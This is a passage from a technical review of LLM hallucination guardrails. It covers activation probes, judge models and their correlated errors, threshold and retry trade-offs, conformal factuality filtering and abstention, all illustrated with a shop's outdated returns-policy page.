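The paper describes the fall for perplexity as 45.9%, but that figure is the difference divided by the new value. Relative to the old value, the fall is about 31%. This is still severe, because perplexity's margin over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three sets of questions, Eigenscore also fell, from 0.763 to 0.686, but perplexity and semantic entropy each rose by about 0.01.

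Length explains part of the distortion. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, whether or not they were true, so any detector that tends to flag long answers looked good. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Length remained a strong competitor even with the GPT-4o-mini labels. When the prompt included a few example answers, the average length of the sampled answers had these AUROCs compared with the other detectors:

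| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average answer length | 0.721 | 0.713 |

GPT-4o-mini's labels are better than those from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, but they are still a model's judgments. Three people checked 200 answers, a sample chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. They judged about a quarter of the answers that GPT-4o-mini had marked wrong to be correct, compared with about 60% of those that ROUGE-L had marked wrong.

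Word-overlap labels still produce high scores. In *HalluGuard*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of label to evaluate a detector based on a theory of how models learn. On RAGTruth questions answered by the model QwQ-32B, the detector's AUROC was 0.846 with word-overlap labels, which is the figure they highlight in the text, and 0.718 with a judge's labels.

### Long answers

The best results on long answers come from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which used more careful labels. Models wrote detailed answers about subjects such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date, citation or similar detail and labelled it as supported or not. A probe trained on these labels scores every token, so it can flag an invented court case while the model is still writing.

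On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. Adding small trainable parts to the language model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90, but a guardrail that leaves the model unchanged could not do this. The probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, although they had been trained only on factual details. Probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but those trained on short answers did not work well on long ones.

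Claude can search for facts that the model being tested may lack, so these labels are more accurate than Mistral-7B's assessment of a passage, but they still contain many mistakes. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia text, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. If one detail in five is false and these rates hold, about 44% of the details Claude labels as hallucinated will be true.

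Random labelling errors would make the probe look worse than it is, but systematic ones could make it look better. Obeso and colleagues also counted a detail as hallucinated if Claude found too little information to decide, so the probe may have partly learned to flag obscure facts.

### Small models that read another model's answer

A company that can't see the activations of the model it uses can give the finished answer to a small open model and read that model's activations instead. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, gave the source, question and answer to four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states over the answer at a middle layer and trained a logistic regression probe on 15,090 human-labelled RAGTruth answers. The probes' AUROCs on the test answers ranged from 0.879 to 0.894, and each check took 60 to 198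 milliseconds. Averaging the best probe's score with that of a detector that marks unsupported passages raised the AUROC to 0.924.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the same four models directly whether any part of the answer lacked support, which gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. They used a single untuned prompt, so better prompts would probably narrow the gap, but the activations evidently contain information missing from the models' own verdicts.

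Good labels mattered more than the amount of data. Probes trained on questions with word-overlap labels and no source had AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.723, despite having at least six times as many examples. Removing the largest of the other differences between these probes and the better-labelled ones cut the AUROC gap to between 0.08 and 0.21, so poor labels and missing sources probably account for much of it.

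The headline figures somewhat overstate the probes' performance, because RAGTruth mixes answers from six models whose hallucination rates range from 9% to 56%. A detector can score higher by recognizing the style of an error-prone model. When Rathmayr and colleagues measured the best probe on one model's answers at a time, its average AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.857. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contained hallucinations, its F1 at the default threshold was about 0.40. Since most answers from a good model are right, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

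*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) used a richer set of measurements, including how much the reading model attends to the source. The seven reading models ranged from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, but all had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84 on RAGTruth. A shop could therefore run this kind of check on modest hardware. On HaluEval's constructed errors, all seven had AUROCs above 0.99.

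### New subjects and new models

A probe can perform much worse on material unlike its training data. The following table compares AUROCs before and after such a change, with ranges where a study used several reading models:

| Study | Familiar material | Change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi | 0.783 | Different subject and task | 0.563 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues, question answering | 0.858–0.870 | From RAGTruth to HaluEval | 0.837–0.943 |
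| Rathmayr and colleagues, summaries | 0.770–0.838 | From RAGTruth to HaluEval | 0.643–0.704 |
| Singh and colleagues | 0.814–0.837 | From RAGTruth to LLM-AggreFact | 0.733–0.768 |

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on neurons from five open models in six areas, including law, finance, science and computer code. A classifier trained in one area did little better than guessing in another. But the tasks differed as much as the subjects, since the law questions asked what a court had held and the finance questions asked whether a phrase was positive or negative. A classifier trained on customers' questions about returns would probably lose less on their questions about warranties. *HACK* (2025) supports the view that smaller changes do less harm, since its probes lost less than 5% when only the prompt style changed.

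Technical differences between training and test data can also greatly reduce a detector's performance. Singh and colleagues cut their training sources to 1,200 characters, while those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. As a result, some measurements that had been associated with hallucination in training were associated with its absence on LLM-AggreFact. The probes' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, was 67–70%, while MiniCheck, an entailment model built for this kind of check, reached 75%. But on RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues found that MiniCheck had an AUROC of 0.663, far below that of their own probes. The detector that does best on a benchmark may therefore not do best on a company's own documents.

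A probe that reads the assistant model's activations usually needs retraining when that model changes. A probe that uses a separate model to read the finished text is much less affected. Rathmayr and colleagues retrained their probes without answers from one of the six models, then tested them on that model's answers and reported a loss of no more than about 0.02 AUROC. All six models date from 2023, so a late-2026 model could make errors less like those in the probes' training data. The reading model itself must stay exactly the same. When the team accidentally loaded it with a different numerical precision, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Compressing the reading model to save memory could therefore make the guardrail less accurate.

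### Steering a model towards abstention

If a hallucination can be detected from a model's activations, changing those activations might prevent it. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection Without Correction*, using 500 trivia questions and seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. They computed the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers, then added or subtracted multiples of it just before the model began to answer. No multiple corrected a wrong answer in any model. They changed only one layer at one position, so a broader intervention might do better.

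Their probes were also weaker detectors than the model's own token probabilities in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.671, compared with 0.752 for token probabilities. A probe can, however, give a score before the model writes its first word, when the answer has no token probabilities to measure. For Qwen2.5-7B, this early score had an AUROC of 0.630.

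Steering a model towards abstention should be easier than steering it towards the right answer, because the model doesn't have to know the answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model wrote its first word, they compared its score for the most likely token that would start an answer with its score for the most likely token that would start a phrase such as "I don't know". They then identified the components that shift this comparison, typically about 5% of those in each model. The components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the result.

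Nguyen and colleagues tried amplifying the parts that favour abstention by a factor of up to three. They also trained a small classifier, in effect a probe, to read the parts on both sides and decide whether the model should answer:

| Method | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original preference | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplified abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |
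| Trained classifier | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

Amplifying the parts of the model involved in abstention removed a third of the unsupported answers, but the model also declined many more questions it could have answered. Even thousandfold amplification did not eliminate unsupported answers. The classifier reduced both kinds of error but still let the model answer 24.5% of the unanswerable questions. That figure follows from the classifier's reported accuracy of 81.4%, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

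These tests cover only questions that have no answer or whose answer is missing from the text, so they don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. The headphones question looks answerable because the stale page gives a clear period, so even an assistant with better abstention signals would have no reason to decline it.

### What a judge adds and what it shares

A judge can add something the assistant's first answer lacked. It can use more computation to compare the answer with the source, which is probably why GPT-4o-mini did much better than similarity scores on HaluEval. It can search for new evidence, as Claude did for the probe labels. A judge from another company may also have been trained on facts missing from the assistant's training data.

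But language models learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

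Suppose a judge approves an answer only if it would have given the same one, and it also gets wrong half of the questions the assistant gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge will approve 30% of the assistant's wrong answers. If their wrong answers were chosen at random, it would approve only 17%. The judge will also reject every right answer to a question it gets wrong itself, so a weak judge can reject many of a strong assistant's right answers.

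Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but a judge from another company can still share errors with the model it checks. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for which company made each model. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. The questions were multiple-choice and had few wrong answers to choose from, so models may agree less often on errors in free text.

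Several studies have also reported that judges favour their own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that uncertainty explained part of this effect, since a model that can't answer a question may also fail to recognize the better of two answers. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse and replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. If the judge still chose the worse answer about as often, favouritism couldn't be the main cause.

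About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance under this test. On a set of open-ended requests, for example, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own worse answer 39% of the time, only 7 percentage points more often than it chose another model's worse answer. For Gemma-2-9B, the difference was still 23 points. A company can avoid self-preference by using a different model as the judge, but that model will still be unreliable on questions it can't answer.

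Without search, even a very capable judge cannot detect that the answer to the headphones question is out of date. Suppose the judge receives only the question and the answer "30 days". It may approve the answer because its training data included the shop's old policy, or just because 30 days is a common period. If it approves the answer 95% of the time, its verdict was right 95% of the time before the policy changed and is right 5% of the time now, because the judge has the same information in both cases. A probe has the same problem, since the assistant's activations on the stale page are the same before and after the change.

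Giving the judge web search might not help, because the shop's website still lists 30 days. The judge would then find support for the wrong answer and might approve it even more often. Even a small judge would probably catch the error if it could read the manager's email about the new policy.

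## Thresholds, retries and statistical guarantees

A score-based guardrail needs a threshold, whether its score comes from an entailment model, repeated answers or a judge. A stricter threshold blocks more hallucinations but also more correct answers.

### What a threshold costs

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 5% are false. Its guardrail has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%:

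| | Blocked | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Right answers | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| All answers | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The guardrail reduces the share of false answers users see from 5% to about 1.2%. But 70% of the answers it blocks are right, because the assistant gives 19 right answers for every false one. If the assistant improved so that only 1% of its answers were false, the same guardrail would block 990 right answers for every 80 false ones, so about 93% of the answers it blocked would be right.

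The developer can move the threshold, but each further step usually costs more than the last. For the original assistant, three settings of the same score might look like this:

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | False answers shown | Right answers blocked | False share of shown answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 2% | 250 | 190 | 2.6% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 100 | 950 | 1.2% |
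| Strict | 95% | 40% | 25 | 3,800 | 0.4% |

Going from lenient to medium stops 150 more false answers but blocks 760 more correct ones, or about five correct answers for each false one stopped. Going from medium to strict blocks 38 more correct answers for each additional false one stopped. The strict setting therefore makes sense only if showing a false answer does at least 38 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. That may be true for drug doses in a hospital, but probably not for return periods in a shop.

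The 1.2% is also an average, and hard questions do much worse. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the effect of a check as a multiplication of the odds that an answer is right:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of right answers that pass / share of false answers that pass)

At the medium setting, the odds that an answer is correct rise from 19:1 to 85.5:1 once it passes, a factor of 4.5 (0.9 / 0.2). If the assistant gets a question right only 30% of the time, the same factor raises the odds from 0.43:1 to 1.93:1, so about a third of the answers that pass will still be false.

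### Two guardrails in a row

Suppose every answer that passes the first guardrail then goes through a second with the same recall and false positive rate. If the second guardrail's misses are independent of the first one's, it will catch 80 of the 100 remaining false answers, and 20 will get through. If it misses the same false answers, all 100 will get through.

The second guardrail can also block more right answers. If its false alarms are independent of the first's, it will block another 855, for a total of 1,805. In the worst case, it blocks those 855 but misses the same false answers as the first, so the false share of what users see rises from 1.2% to 1.3%.

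Real guardrails usually fall between these extremes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes a blind spot, a set of errors that the assistant tends to make and the check tends to miss. Suppose that 75 of the 500 false answers pass every check of this kind, while each of the other 425 has about a 6% chance of passing. The first guardrail lets through 100, the second reduces this to about 76, and further checks of this kind can't bring it below 75. Language models make many of the same errors, so two judges may well share a blind spot. The recall of each guardrail doesn't show how far their misses overlap, so the developer has to measure the overlap on the assistant's own false answers.

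Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined two deliberately different checks. One was an instruction telling the model to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. The other was a gate that averaged three signals: agreement among three answers, stability when the question was reworded, and the share of the answer's words found in the source. The test had ten answerable questions and ten whose sources contradicted each other, along with 30 others. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

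| Check | Answerable questions lost | Contradictory sources, answered anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Instruction | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The gate missed the contradictions because the model picked one source and consistently repeated its answer, in words that appeared in the source. Hintsanen concludes that the two checks complement each other, but on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o the combination did no better than the instruction alone. The gate was more useful with a weaker model. When GPT-3.5-turbo received 100 questions with no source, it followed the instruction on only 62, and the gate blocked all 100. The model should have abstained on all of them, though, so that test couldn't show whether the gate also blocks answers it should allow.

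### Retrying until an answer passes

Instead of refusing after a block, a system can have the model try again. Suppose the model doesn't know the answer, so that every attempt is false, and a false answer passes the guardrail 20% of the time. With one attempt, the user sees a falsehood 20% of the time. With up to three independent attempts, the chance is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ ≈ 49%

With up to ten attempts, it is 89%.

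Retrying also recovers right answers that the guardrail blocked by mistake. Suppose that, in the example of 10,000 answers, the assistant always gets 9,500 of the questions right and the other 500 wrong, and that the guardrail's errors are independent from one attempt to the next:

| Policy | Right answers shown | False answers shown | False share of shown answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
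| Block, no retry | 8,550 | 100 | 1.2% |
| Up to three attempts | about 9,490 | 244 | 2.5% |
| Retry without limit | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |

With unlimited independent retries, every question eventually gets an answer that passes, so the guardrail only wastes computation. In practice, attempts are rarely independent. For example, if the model repeats a false answer word for word, a deterministic check that rejected it once will reject it every time.

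Most models get the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If b is the chance that an attempt is wrong and passes the check, and s is the chance that it passes at all, then the answer that finally passes is wrong with probability b / s. Suppose the model gets a question right 30% of the time, and the check passes 20% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. Then b is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and s is 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41, so 34% of the answers that pass are wrong, however many attempts are allowed. Allowing up to three attempts instead of one raises the chance that the user gets a right answer from 27% to 52%, but it also raises the chance of a wrong one from 14% to 27%.

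Errors also accumulate when an AI agent performs several steps and retries each until it passes. If each accepted step has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, a ten-step task has an 11% chance of containing at least one error.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often incorrect programs pass a benchmark's tests. They had models write at least 200 solutions per task for one benchmark, kept those that passed its ordinary tests, and then checked these against a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models wrote more solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. For several models, even unlimited retries could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

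They also calculated how many attempts a system should make if a right solution earns one point, a wrong solution that passes loses up to eight, and giving up scores zero. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the cost of computation, because the tasks that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. For some weak models, the best number was zero. If a check never passes a wrong answer, as with a proof checker given the right formal statement, a system can keep retrying for as long as its computing budget allows.

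*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test on 72 programming tasks. When a model's first solution failed the public tests, the model wrote one new solution and one repaired version. Of the solutions that passed the public tests, 25 of 69 from a model called Ornith and 11 of 62 from Gemma failed the final tests. Most of these failures were first attempts, which the system had accepted without a retry. Among solutions accepted after a retry, 8 of 15 from Ornith and 2 of 13 from Gemma failed the final tests. Retries therefore failed more often than first attempts for Ornith but not for Gemma, and the samples are too small to show whether this holds generally.

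A retry loop also selects for whatever raises the score, which may have little to do with truth. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* found that adding harmless, content-free sentences to a summary could raise its score on most of the automatic metrics tested. Among several false answers, one with such padding is therefore more likely to pass. The loop can even replace a true answer with a false one. In the headphones case, a grounding check that uses the stale page will reject "14 days", and if the next attempt is "30 days", the customer will see that answer.

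### Conformal filtering step by step

A developer who chooses a threshold by trial and error has no guarantee about future answers. Conformal factuality filtering, which Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, provides one. It removes individual claims from an answer instead of blocking the whole answer, and sets the threshold in advance from labelled examples. Sinha's thresholds for catching 95% of hallucinations come from the same family of methods.

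1. The developer collects n questions like those that users ask, has the assistant answer them, and splits each answer into claims.
2. The guardrail scores every claim, and a person or a model labels it true or false.
3. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. The filter will keep only claims that score above the threshold, so this is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
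4. The developer sorts the n thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerable error rate.
5. When a user asks a new question, the system splits the answer into claims, drops those that score at or below the chosen threshold, and joins the rest into a reply.

Suppose one of the calibration answers, as the labelled examples are called, contains these claims:

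| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "You can return the headphones" | 0.95 | Yes |
| "You need the receipt" | 0.81 | Yes |
| "We pay the postage" | 0.62 | No |
| "Refunds take five days" | 0.40 | Yes |

The threshold for this answer is 0.62, which removes the false claim about postage but also the true one about refunds. If the developer has 19 calibration answers and tolerates an error rate of 10%, the filter uses the threshold at position 20 × 0.9 = 18 in ascending order, which is the second-highest. If that threshold is 0.88, the filter keeps only the first claim in the table.

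The method guarantees that:

P(all kept claims are true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions. The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. When all 20 thresholds are sorted, the new one is equally likely to be in any position. It therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th calibration threshold, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

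The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, though a bad score makes the filter remove more true claims. But it does require exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration and live examples carries no information. In practice, the live questions and answers have to resemble the calibration ones.

The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. If 80% of questions are easy and the filter succeeds on 97.5% of them, it can fail on 40% of the hard ones and still succeed on 90% overall. Ye, Pan and Li, in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, propose a threshold that varies with features of the question, so that the filter is stricter on hard questions and removes less on easy ones.

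Finally, the labels have to be right. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built TRIVIA+) used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to label its claims. On 200 of the claims, the model agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. The model was thus about as reliable as one student, but neither is accurate enough to support a literal promise of 95% truth.

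The labels also determine what the guarantee covers. In their tests, Chen and colleagues counted a claim as factual if a reference text supported it, so the guarantee there covers only whether that text supports the claim.

### Empty answers

A reply with no claims satisfies the guarantee because it contains nothing false, so a filter can reach its target by deleting nearly everything. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) found this when filtering GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions that require combining several documents. With a 95% target, 97.2% of the replies counted as fully supported, but only 10.8% contained any claims, and only 78% of those were fully supported. With a 90% target, 52% of the replies contained claims, and 84% of those were fully supported. The stricter target therefore left users with fewer answers without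 making the remaining ones more reliable.

In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), the same researchers repeated the experiment with a current model, GPT-6 Luna, which could decide for itself whether to search again. These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google:

| Target | Replies with any claims | Claims kept | Fully supported, among replies with claims |
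|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |

For every 100 questions, the strictest filter reduced replies with an unsupported claim from 35 to about 2, but it also reduced fully supported replies from 65 to about 15. On trivia questions, where the unfiltered answers were better, 51% of replies still contained claims after filtering at the 95% target, and 96% of those were fully supported.

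These experiments probably exaggerate how much the filter must remove. Each used only 60 questions per dataset, 30 of them for calibration. At a 95% target, the rule then picks the highest of the 30 thresholds, so a single false claim with a very high score can empty most of the replies. A larger calibration set would make the filter less sensitive to one bad example. The score was also crude, because it measured similarity instead of entailment. It multiplied the similarity between the search query and a passage by the similarity between that passage and the claim.

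Chen and colleagues also found that high targets left many replies empty, even though they used better scores and gave the assistant a reference text that contained the answer or enough to work it out. Every empty reply in their tests was therefore a failure rather than a sensible refusal. They argue that researchers should report how many replies contain claims and whether those claims are enough to answer the question.

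In their comparison of scoring methods on short biographies, a small entailment model did at least as well as asking an LLM to rate each claim. They report that it used over 100 times less computation. Their own compute estimates imply about 29 times less than a single LLM rating, but they often averaged five ratings per claim, which would account for the difference.

### When live answers differ from the calibration set

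A company might save money by calibrating its filter on an existing set of labelled answers. Chen and colleagues tested this by calibrating on 50 human-labelled claims from GPT-4 and then filtering answers by smaller open models. The share of replies with only factual claims often fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on maths problems. The filter met its targets much more closely when they calibrated it on 50 questions answered by the model being tested. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because people labelled the first set and gpt-5-nano labelled the second. With some entailment scores, the filter stayed on target for one model, but only by removing far more true claims, and it missed the target for another.

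The same researchers then simulated a sudden increase in hallucinations by replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones written by gpt-5-nano. The more they replaced, the further the filter fell below its target. On maths problems, even 10% caused a rapid drop. The filter met its target again when they added the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set, but many more replies came out empty. When they added 10% to the calibration set and the test answers contained 25%, the filter still fell far short.

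This was a harsh test, since few assistants suddenly start getting a quarter of their claims wrong. But a failed search or a bad batch of documents could have a similar effect for a while, and the company wouldn't know what proportion of wrong claims to prepare for.

A company can also break the guarantee by changing how it runs its model, even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested two such changes in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. One was quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The other was a change in temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable options.

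They used a related conformal method for multiple-choice and classification tasks, which returns a list of options and guarantees that the list includes the right one at least 90% of the time. Eight small models each ran at three levels of precision and four temperatures, giving 12 combinations. The following table shows how often the list included the right option when the models ran at the lowest precision and lowest temperature:

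| Test set | Calibrated at the same settings | Calibrated at other settings, average | Calibrated at the worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

A threshold calibrated at one temperature can exclude the right answer at another. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model assigns a probability of 80% to a wrong option and 20% to the right one. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 67% and 33%, and at 0.5 they become 94% and 6%. If calibration at a temperature of 2 produces a rule that lists every option above 20%, the rule will include the right option at that temperature but omit it at 0.5.

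Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantization can each cause failures, but temperature seems to have been the main cause. On MMLU-Pro, the average of 63.9% barely changed when they included models running at all three levels of precision. It rose to 84.2% when they kept the lowest precision and included all four temperatures. They didn't test claim filtering, where the effect could be smaller if a separate model scores the claims. Even so, a company that changes either setting should calibrate again. It could also calibrate at every setting it might use and choose the most cautious threshold. In the audit, this restored the 90% rate in nearly all cases but produced longer lists. In claim filtering, it would instead produce more empty replies.

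If the mix of questions changes, the developer may be able to adjust without new labels. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the live ones. They train a classifier to tell the two sets apart from their embeddings. A calibration question that the classifier mistakes for a live one gets a high weight. On multiple-choice exam questions, the weighted method came closer to the promised rate than the standard method did.

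Reweighting can help the shop if customers start asking more about warranties and less about returns. But it can't help when the shop cuts the return period, because the question stays the same and only the right answer changes. "30 days" will still be labelled as true in the calibration set until somebody corrects it.

### Right answers lost to abstention

Studies of abstention often report how many errors a method avoids but not how many right answers it loses. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of 1,000 questions, the first gives about 50 right answers and almost no wrong ones, and the second gives 720 right and 80 wrong. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of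 questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison requires both models to answer the same share of questions.

A model that abstains can avoid many hallucinations while losing few correct answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% and declined the rest, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and declined hardly any. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many of those they would have answered correctly.

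In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) scored an open model, Qwen3-14B, on both its right answers and its errors. For a chosen threshold τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention scores zero. At a τ of 0.85, for example, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above τ.

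They compared several ways to decide which answers to show. The simplest was to state the threshold in the prompt and let the model abstain. Another asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True", either as it was or after adjustment on 500 labelled answers. The third was a trained selector, a copy of the model that they fine-tuned on 8,000 labelled answers to recognize right ones. These are the results per 100 questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85:

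| Method | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | NQ-Open, right | NQ-Open, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 45.3 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 42.3 |
| Model's own confidence | 45.7 | 25.3 | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| The same, adjusted | 15.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, adjusting the model's confidence prevented about 21 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 30 right ones. The selector prevented the same number of wrong answers and lost 19 right ones. Reporting only the errors avoided would make the two methods look equally good.

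Terven and colleagues tested the selector on a different set of questions, NQ-Open, without retraining or readjusting it. It still had the best balance of right and wrong answers, but 43% of the answers it showed were wrong. Its average score was −0.012, slightly worse than the zero it would have earned by never answering. It scored 0.042 on TriviaQA at the same thresholds.

The grading was probably too harsh, because it required an exact match with a reference answer. One of the researchers, using suggestions from ChatGPT, reviewed 62 answers that had been marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct. The sample wasn't representative, so it doesn't give an error rate for the whole test. But correcting only those answers raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, and a full review might bring it above zero. The selector was also trained on exact-match labels, so it may have learned to withhold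 some correct answers that exact matching marks as wrong.

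## Whether a guardrail could ever remove all hallucinations

Better scores, labels and thresholds can prevent many of a guardrail's errors but not all of them, because the same evidence can accompany both a true answer and a false one. Several papers make broader claims, including that hallucination is inevitable, but most of their theorems aren't about a guardrail that checks one answer.

### Two situations that look the same

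The stored returns page supports the answer "You have 30 days" whether the return period is still 30 days today or has already changed to 14.

1. A guardrail's verdict depends only on its input: the question, the answer, and whatever documents and scores it receives.
2. The input is the same in both versions of today, but the answer is true in one and false in the other.
3. The guardrail therefore treats both versions alike. If it passes the answer, it passes a falsehood in the version where the period has changed. If it blocks the answer, it blocks a truth in the version where the period hasn't changed.

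Making the guardrail random doesn't help. If it passes the answer with probability q, it errs with probability q in the version where the answer is false and 1 − q in the version where it is true, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. Making the guardrail more capable doesn't help either, as the judge models showed.

The argument doesn't show how often such errors happen. If the shop changes its policy every two years and corrects the page a week later, the page is wrong about 1% of the time. A guardrail that passes "30 days" whenever the page lists it will be right on about 99% of days.

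### Ways around the argument

A program's verdict depends on its input, but a developer can add to that input. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues that a supervisor who sees only a model's text, and can check only some of it, can't reliably tell plausible inventions from truthful answers. Systems that also reveal information about the model's internal state can escape this limit. This information helps when the model is guessing, because its token probabilities or activations may differ from those when it recalls a learned fact. It doesn't help in the returns page example, because the model's internal state is the same in both scenarios.

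The second step fails when the input determines the correct answer. The sum 3 + 8 is 11 in every situation, so there is no pair of situations where "11" is true in one and false in the other. Formal proofs and complete registers also rule out such pairs, within the limits already described. The shop could do the same for return periods by making a new period take effect only when someone enters it in a database. The entry would then determine the policy, as a software repository determines which packages people can install, and a guardrail that read the database could not be out of date.

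A guardrail cannot look up a fact that nobody has recorded, such as an unlisted birthday or what a user meant by an ambiguous question. In an example from OpenAI, a user asking about phones means landlines but gets an answer about mobile phones. Another user could send the same words and mean mobile phones.

The third step assumes that the guardrail must either pass or block the answer. The guardrail could instead rewrite the answer as "Our returns page lists 30 days", which is true in both versions. But the new wording no longer answers the customer's question, and a customer who takes it as a promise will still come back too late.

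### Learning to detect falsehoods from true statements

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a detector that learns from examples. In their setup, K is the set of all true statements and G is the set of everything the language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

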